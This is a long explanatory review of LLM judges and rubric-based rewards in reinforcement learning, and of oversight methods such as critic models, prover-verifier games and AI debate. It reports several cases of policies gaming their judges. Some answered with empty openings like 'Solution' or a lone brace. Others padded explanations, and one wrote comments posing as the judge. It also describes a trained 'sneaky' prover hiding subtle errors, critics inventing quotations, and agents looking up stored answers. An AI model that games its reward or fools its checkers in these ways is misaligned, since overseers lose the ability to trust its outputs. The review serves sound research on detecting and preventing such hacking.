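All three versions look equally good on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only those would miss the difference. The difference matters in training because a policy that finds a way to get undeserved credit will keep using it. Even the best version gave undeserved credit in almost a fifth of the cases designed to fool it, partly because a language model still has to extract the values.

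The original model averaged 73.5% across 15 tests of image understanding. Training it on each of three datasets raised this average to 76.4–77.4% with ordinary RLVR and 77.7–78.2% with RLR3.

### Better reasoning, or a better match to the judge's taste?

A policy's score can rise because its answers improve or because it learns what the judge scores highly. Yang and colleagues describe judges' scores as proxies for the intended goal, and the two can diverge during training. Evidence from other sources is therefore much more valuable than the training judge's own scores.

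By this standard, the HealthBench result in *Rubrics as Rewards* is weak, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* has a different problem, because it built its 13 health criteria from HealthBench's rubrics and so trained the policy on a general version of the marking scheme. Physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria, but in both projects a language model decided whether the answers met them.

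The GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence of reasoning because the questions have fixed answers. But a relative gain of 7% is small, since it would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%. The gain is also measured against a judge that had no reference answer. When Gunjal and colleagues gave the plain judge a reference answer too, the advantage of rubrics was much smaller.

The judges of the stories were more independent. The policy had trained against a small Qwen model, but three much stronger models from other companies compared its stories with the original model's and scored both sets against a rubric.

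| Outside judge | Trained model preferred | Rubric score before training | Rubric score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.3% | 45.4 | 50.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.2% | 40.8 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 51.2 | 58.1 |

All three language model judges preferred the trained model's stories in direct comparisons, although Claude's rubric scores did not rise. Language models may share tastes, so the human results matter more. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. The trained model must have learned something more general than the preferences of one small judge. But the annotators compared it only with the original model, so their verdicts don't show that *Rubric Curriculum RL* beats other kinds of rubric training.

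A preference test suits fiction, where pleasing readers is much of the goal. A similar test would be less reassuring in medicine or law unless experts checked the content, because a reader may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. RLR3 provides some evidence of better reasoning, since it beat RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points on tests where many answers were marked by rules. But those questions had correct answers, and so did most of the criteria it trained on. The clearest gains in accuracy therefore come from tasks that a program can partly check, while the best evidence from human judgments comes from fiction, where accuracy matters little.

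## What happens when a model is trained against a judge that makes mistakes?

When few proofs are right, even a fairly accurate judge can give most of its rewards to wrong ones, as GPT-5.5's error rates showed. Suppose that 1% of a policy's attempted proofs are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of right proofs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 right proofs and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the 585 accepted proofs are right.

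The same judge does much better on easy problems and much worse on very hard ones.

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Real judges can be about this inaccurate. When Mahdavi and colleagues gave a Qwen model one general-purpose set of instructions for judging contest proofs, it accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

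### Checking the same proof again

Requiring several checks to agree helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. In the example, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is right by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99 after one acceptance and 324 to 99 after two, which is a 77% chance of being right.

Now suppose that 1% of wrong proofs contain an error that no check can detect. A single check still accepts 5% of wrong proofs overall, and its other mistakes are random.

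| Checks that must all accept | Right proofs that survive | Accepted proofs that are right, if mistakes are independent | Accepted proofs that are right, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 81% | 77% | 41% |
| 3 | 73% | 98% | 42% |
| 4 | 66% | 99.9% | 40% |

With the blind spot, a fourth check makes things slightly worse. Almost all the wrong proofs left in the pool are ones no check can catch, so further checks mostly throw out correct proofs.

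Judges from different companies might be expected to have different blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different they are, using nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. A standard formula converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

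effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Kohli found a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

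People often disagree about these questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be readings that a minority of people would accept. But other tasks give similar results. When Mahdavi and colleagues averaged several judges' scores to pick the best proof, the average usually did no better than the best judge alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by another kind of judge.

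*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains one cause of a judge's mistakes: it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. Shared errors may also be why NVIDIA's verifiers and an outside jury both overrated the company's 2026 olympiad proofs by about two points. Looking for disagreement can't catch such errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a consistent shared error produces no contradiction.

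### A policy that answers "Solution"

The arithmetic so far assumes that the policy keeps making the same kinds of mistake, but training changes which mistakes it makes. If the judge accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than others, the policy learns to produce more of that kind, and the 5% error rate rises.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from one training run, in which the policy stopped solving problems and began to answer in fewer than 30 tokens, with phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these responses as correct, even though it had the reference answer and only needed to compare each response with it.

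Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten empty responses, including a blank space and a single colon. These are the results on questions from many school and university subjects.

| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted for the worst of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
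| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after repair | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The repair added 20,000 fragments to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Each fragment was the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled as wrong. The training set contained none of the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something general about empty openings. It still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help.

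Some, but not all, newer judges resist these tricks without special training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 such responses on two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost never accepted the others. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 85% of problems.

### Which loophole does training find first?

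A loophole matters only if the policy stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates:

rewards per step = responses per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 4% of them consist of "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 61% of those, the pattern earns about six rewards per step. If the judge accepts "{" 63% of the time but the policy writes it in only 0.3% of responses, "{" earns about one reward every two steps. Training should therefore reinforce "Thought process:" first, even though the judge accepts "{" at a slightly higher rate.

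Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges. A loophole took over in 12 runs, and the first to do so was always the one with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first loophole in only six of those runs. The researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data, because their small model otherwise produced one only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Without planting, no loophole took over within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which loophole takes over first, but provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

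Every takeover happened on hard problems, because an accepted attempt has a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are accepted. In a group of 16, a single accepted attempt has an advantage of +3.87, while eight accepted attempts have +1 each. On a problem that the policy can't solve, an empty phrase may be the only attempt that gets a reward.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited in training. On the hard problems, a judge with 98% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while the model it was built from, with 93% accuracy, was exploited in one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) likewise found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than fixed rules on existing answers but easier to hack in training.

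Real systems have had the same trouble with less obvious tricks. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test for AI agents, describes an agent trained with the test's model judge as a reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass them. Adding a style check stopped this.

### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

A judge's errors do the most damage when they all push the policy the same way. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) could measure the damage exactly. Their policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so they could compute which facts had actually decided each outcome and give every explanation a true score. The policy's true score started at 0.73.

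| What the training reward measured | Final training score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the explanation cited the right facts and only those | – | 0.87 |
| Whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Whether the explanation gave the right decision | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The second reward had no penalty for irrelevant facts, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. In one explanation it cited eight facts when only three had affected the decision. The third reward reached its maximum almost at once, and the policy then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random errors in reading the explanations only weakened the learning, and a language model judge did no measurable harm, because it still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Padding did damage in every repeat run, though the amount varied.

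### A weak judge and a strong judge for the same rubrics

Nobody can compute a true score for open-ended questions, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) instead. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions with rubrics. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. The panel scored the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

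With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, the team identified the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, every 25 steps, and counted how many of these credits all three panel models rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
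| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the share of newly credited items that the panel judged absent from the policy's answers had risen to about two thirds. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise. HealthBench scores peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps with the weak judge and then fell to 27.7%, while with the strong judge they reached about 32% and stayed there.

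The rejected credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some. For the patient with acidic blood, a criterion might ask for the first dose and the reason for it, and the judge might give credit for the dose alone. In the second, the judge filled in a claim that the answer only hinted at. In the third, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions, so a stronger judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

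The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in its runs may have been deserved. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts less, so the panel's mistakes are less likely to explain the rise in its runs.

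### Knowing when to stop

The weak judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop. Consulting three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They call this sign the self-internalization gap.

They show the policy the rubric and let it write answers. Then they compute how probable those same answers are for the same policy when it can't see the rubric:

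gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are per token. If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the 40% to 48%, the gap shrinks to about −0.04. A gap near zero means the policy already writes as it would if it could read the rubric.

This works as a measure because the policy does very well when it can see the rubric. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when it could read the criteria, higher than any trained version scored without them. The gap closes as long as training teaches the policy to meet the criteria. With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then held steady or widened. Across the four runs, the gap's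 correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97.

Using the gap to decide when to stop training helped only a little. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak score, while stopping at the judge's highest score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Early stopping prevents further decline, but the policy keeps any bad behaviors it has already learned.

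Another warning sign that needs no panel is growth in the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the gradient grew when a policy began to fool a small judge with stray brackets and web-page tags. Penalising large gradients prevented the worst of this behaviour, and training against a weak judge with the penalty worked as well as training against a stronger judge without it.

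The other sign is in the training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge so that they would know when hacking began. In one run, the judge gave a hidden bonus to answers that praised themselves. The policy took about 460 steps to find this, and its HealthBench score ended at 36.1%, compared with 47.4% after the same training without the bonus. An AI agent that compared early and late answers, without seeing the unbiased scores, dated the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five of six runs. Monitors that read each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six. The agent has not been tested on a judge with several biases at once, as real judges have.

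### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't.

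| Quality, marked from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% was on things it should avoid, such as false claims. Rubric writers can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but listing every way it could be wrong or long-winded is nearly impossible. The policy learned to write answers almost three times as long, with more claims and more false claims.

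In the comparison without the rubric, the judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with errors. Different instructions might have produced a smaller difference, and no doctors compared the answers. But the finding casts doubt on using HealthBench scores as evidence of better medical answers. About three quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics is also on what an answer should contain, and HealthBench scores rose in the same run where the panel judged that the answers got worse.

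The self-internalization gap can't be used to detect this problem because it measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. The gap kept narrowing throughout the runs with the strong judge.

### Making the judge harder to fool

A stronger judge is the best-supported defence against errors in applying a rubric. It cut the overall decline in medical answers from −2.26 to −0.95 and the decline in science from −1.65 to −0.31. But a larger model is not always a better judge. In the tests with empty responses, Qwen2.5-72B was far easier to fool than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

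Retraining a judge on its known failures works well for those failures and similar ones, as the repaired Qwen judge showed. Blocking a single pattern is much less effective. When Lyu and colleagues banned the pattern that had come to dominate a training run, another replaced it, and the ban delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

Adversarial training looks for a judge's failures in advance. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that a judge trained this way accepted an average of 94% fewer wrong answers during reinforcement learning over ten runs. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits and another to recognise them, then cuts the reward for any answer the second model flags. The second model also helped somewhat in subjects it had not trained on. Adversarial training is limited because a judge can learn only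 from attacks that the attacker finds.

Adding judges from other companies protects against judging mistakes less than it appears to. In Kohli's panel, the first five judges supplied 90% of the effective votes, and more complicated ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

A program is a more independent second check because it doesn't share a language model's biases. Yu and colleagues audited their split rubrics and found that program checks, combined with limits on what the language model could see, significantly reduced undeserved credit. Fixed rules tend to err in the opposite direction from judges, by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that they often do this when the format is unexpected, and more so as policies get stronger. It recommends using rules where they work and adding a model only to recover the correct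 answers they reject.

A policy can also cheat a checking program if it can reach it. For example, coding agents have looked up answers in a project's stored history. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) copies only the agent's finished output into a separate workspace for checking. Then one model, which can read the checking program, attacks it while another fixes the weaknesses. This reduced successful attacks and mostly left honest solutions unaffected.

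### Why a kernel fails differently

A language model grading proofs can give marks to a bad proof because it is well written. Ma and colleagues compared a model grader that had a reference solution with one that did not, and examined the 20 proofs on which the two differed most. Four fifths were polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. Gonzalez and colleagues collected proofs that include an attempt to prove a false statement in algebra. Human markers gave it no marks, but the model judges missed the error and rewarded it. Another problem contained a false claim, and a model correctly gave a counterexample, but some judges took marks off because it had not given the requested proof.

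Lean's kernel would reject every proof of the false statement, however well written. In a system such as AlphaProof, which also tries to disprove statements, the counterexample would count as a success. Apart from bugs and cheating inside Lean, errors in formal checking come from the statement being proved. Similarly, in their access-control task, Arunkumar and colleagues gave an otherwise exact checker an outdated set of rules with one rule missing, and it got the decision wrong for 10% of all requests. Nobody could have discovered this without the true rules.

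A policy can exploit a judge's blind spot on every problem, as nearly happened with the lone brace. A mistranslated theorem leads to reward for the wrong proof, but only on that theorem, and the policy can't make the mistranslation worse if someone else has set the statement in advance. A training set full of weak statements is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to look for them, as Tan's model did when it returned 0 for the cowbell problem.

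The protection also depends on the policy having no part in the translation. If a policy writes its own formal statements and a language model approves them, training will favour whatever unfaithful statements that model wrongly approves. Magenta's statement judge has not been tested under this pressure, because the pipeline involved no training.

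## Do these methods help people check what models do?

Most of the checks described so far were for training, which needs far more judgments than people could supply. People still have to decide whether to rely on a trained model's output. They need it to be correct, and they need a way to tell that it is. Lean's kernel accepts Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody could confirm the proof by reading it.

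Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call an output legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any errors. At OpenAI, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, rewarding correct final answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most where checking matters most, on problems that the model often got wrong.

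Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well alone. The simplest method is to have a model point out flaws in the AI's work.

### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. A reader might miss this but can confirm it in seconds, because the text ends with the words "Minecraft Steve".

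People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who did not. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries. The flaws in those summaries were harder to find.

The models also learned to detect whether a summary had any flaws. The same model did both tasks, so whatever it used to detect flaws was also available for writing critiques. The models were still worse at pointing out flaws in critiques than at detecting them, and larger models did not clearly close the gap. Critiques may therefore leave people unaware of some flaws that the model can detect.

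OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of that code, which was easier because they knew which bugs a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT.

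OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who had help from CriticGPT outperformed those who did not 60% of the time. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

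But CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

CriticGPT also re-examined ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again and found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic was therefore useful for choosing which answers to review again, although most of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the improved ratings would train a better model.

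By late 2025, OpenAI had a successor in everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code. They designed it to comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. At 20%, the result is 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute, so the reviewer should stay silent. A checker used only in training can raise more false alarms, because no person has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the training checker and the reviewer as separate tools.

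The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. These rates suggest the reviewer is nearly as useful on AI-written code, though authors may also act on mistaken comments. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. As Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computing budget, the share of known bugs it missed grew faster for Codex's code than for human code. They also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

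Evidence of a defect helps only if people act on it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which people supervised a coding agent whose work contained a silent defect. In one task, they had to notice that the refund logic was wrong, correct it and verify the new version. Some failed even though they had evidence that revealed the defect. Participants did better in the second round, so practice may help.

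### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

A critic explains what is wrong with a solution after someone has written it. Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check, using a game between a large prover and a small verifier. The verifier typically had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
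2. The prover trains on other problems, with instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky one tries to write wrong solutions that it accepts.
3. Solutions from both provers join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts again from the original models.

The reward compares the verifier's score for a solution with the average for its group of attempts. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 0.8 above that average.

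| Role | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, even if the prover did what its role requires. The sneaky prover therefore cannot earn a reward with obvious mistakes, and its wrong solutions give the verifier examples of errors it does not yet detect.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious errors, while its later solutions often had a single subtle error, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The evidence that they got worse is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

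By the end of training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest avoiding it by letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn the result into a readable justification. That would help a person check the answer, but the justification might not show how the first model reached it.

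The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the provers were weak. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were hard for people to judge. The experiments used only grade-school maths with known answers, so they don't show that the method works on research problems.

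### Questioning a stronger prover

A weak checker can sometimes verify a claim that it could never work out itself. Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to them, and a friend claims that the colours differ. The person hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who can't see a difference has to guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, call this kind of exchange an interactive proof.

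Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, adapted the idea by adding a second prover. Two AI systems argue before a judge, and each is rewarded for winning, which gives it a reason to expose the other's mistakes. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one system, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the other system, Bob, chooses a half where she is wrong.

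| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and then notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate takes 20 rounds. If Alice's first count is right, she can defend it in every round, and Bob has no false half to choose.

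Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much debate could add. A fast judge who can only check a proposed solution can handle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this only as an analogy, since people do not follow exact rules when judging.

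They say debate can work in practice only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". This is true in the prime-counting game, because if the total is false, the count for at least one of the halves must also be false. In an ordinary argument, a lie may be hard to locate.

When a lie can be traced to a single step, the judge needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a form of debate called cross-examination. One debater writes down every step of a calculation, the other points to a step they say is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation consists of simple logical operations, the judge has to read at most log₂(number of operations) + 3 bits. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits, most of which give the location of the disputed step.

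But Bob has to find the error, and the original theory assumed that an honest debater could do an exponentially long computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with much less computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check.

A dishonest debater can also break an easy question into parts that are very hard to check. Bob may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which part is wrong. This "obfuscated arguments problem" arose in earlier experiments as well as in theory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that Bob instead estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice must then find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too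 low. If neither can find the flaw, Bob can give low probabilities, and Alice loses because she cannot show that they are unreasonable.

However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose an argument is right only if all 100 of its independent parts are true. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being true, the argument has a 90% chance of being right, but at 99% each, the chance is only 37%. The method therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if she can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences in probability. An early version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which caused an error in its main theorem. A later version corrects the error.

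### Does debate work with real judges?

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone.

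Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

| What people read or did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two models debating | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

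People who read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the group with a single adviser, which left it more room to improve. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly.

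The results for AI judges were less consistent. In one setting tested by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when it had a critique to read. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and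 further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Those experiments did not train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve maths problems and to criticize solutions, while a weaker Gemini model judged. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

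Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written as if by the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
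| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and known answers, but its stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training. A method that stays at its peak performance is therefore much safer than one that declines after peaking.

This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations even under the limit. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

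Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that refuting a lie is easy. They used known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge's verdicts may just have been too fixed or too erratic for the critic to influence.

### A proof nobody reads, or a critique nobody can trust

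If the kernel is sound, a person can rely on a formal proof even from a model that is trying to deceive them, as long as they check the formal statement and its definitions. But the proof may be far too long to help them understand why the theorem is true, and a proof about software may not show what else the software does. For example, the empty-list program had a valid proof but didn't sort anything.

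A written critique could point this out in one sentence. It can also raise concerns that nobody put in a specification. But the critique comes from a model trained to satisfy a judge, and the previous section showed how such training can go wrong.

How much this matters depends on what the critique claims. If it gives an input that makes a program fail, a person can check by running the program, whatever the critic's motives. A report that finds no problems offers nothing to test, so its value depends on how capable and honest the critic is. It is therefore much safer to rely on CriticGPT when it reports a bug than when it reports none. Debate is meant to make the absence of reported faults more informative by rewarding an opponent for finding them, but it works only if the opponent can find faults and the judge can recognise them.

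The two approaches could also support each other. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, two models debate a large code change until they disagree only about which version of a library the software uses, which a person can look up. If the last disagreement were about a mathematical claim, a proof assistant could settle it, and the person would only need to check that the formal statement matched the claim.

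### Does better checking also make AI more capable?

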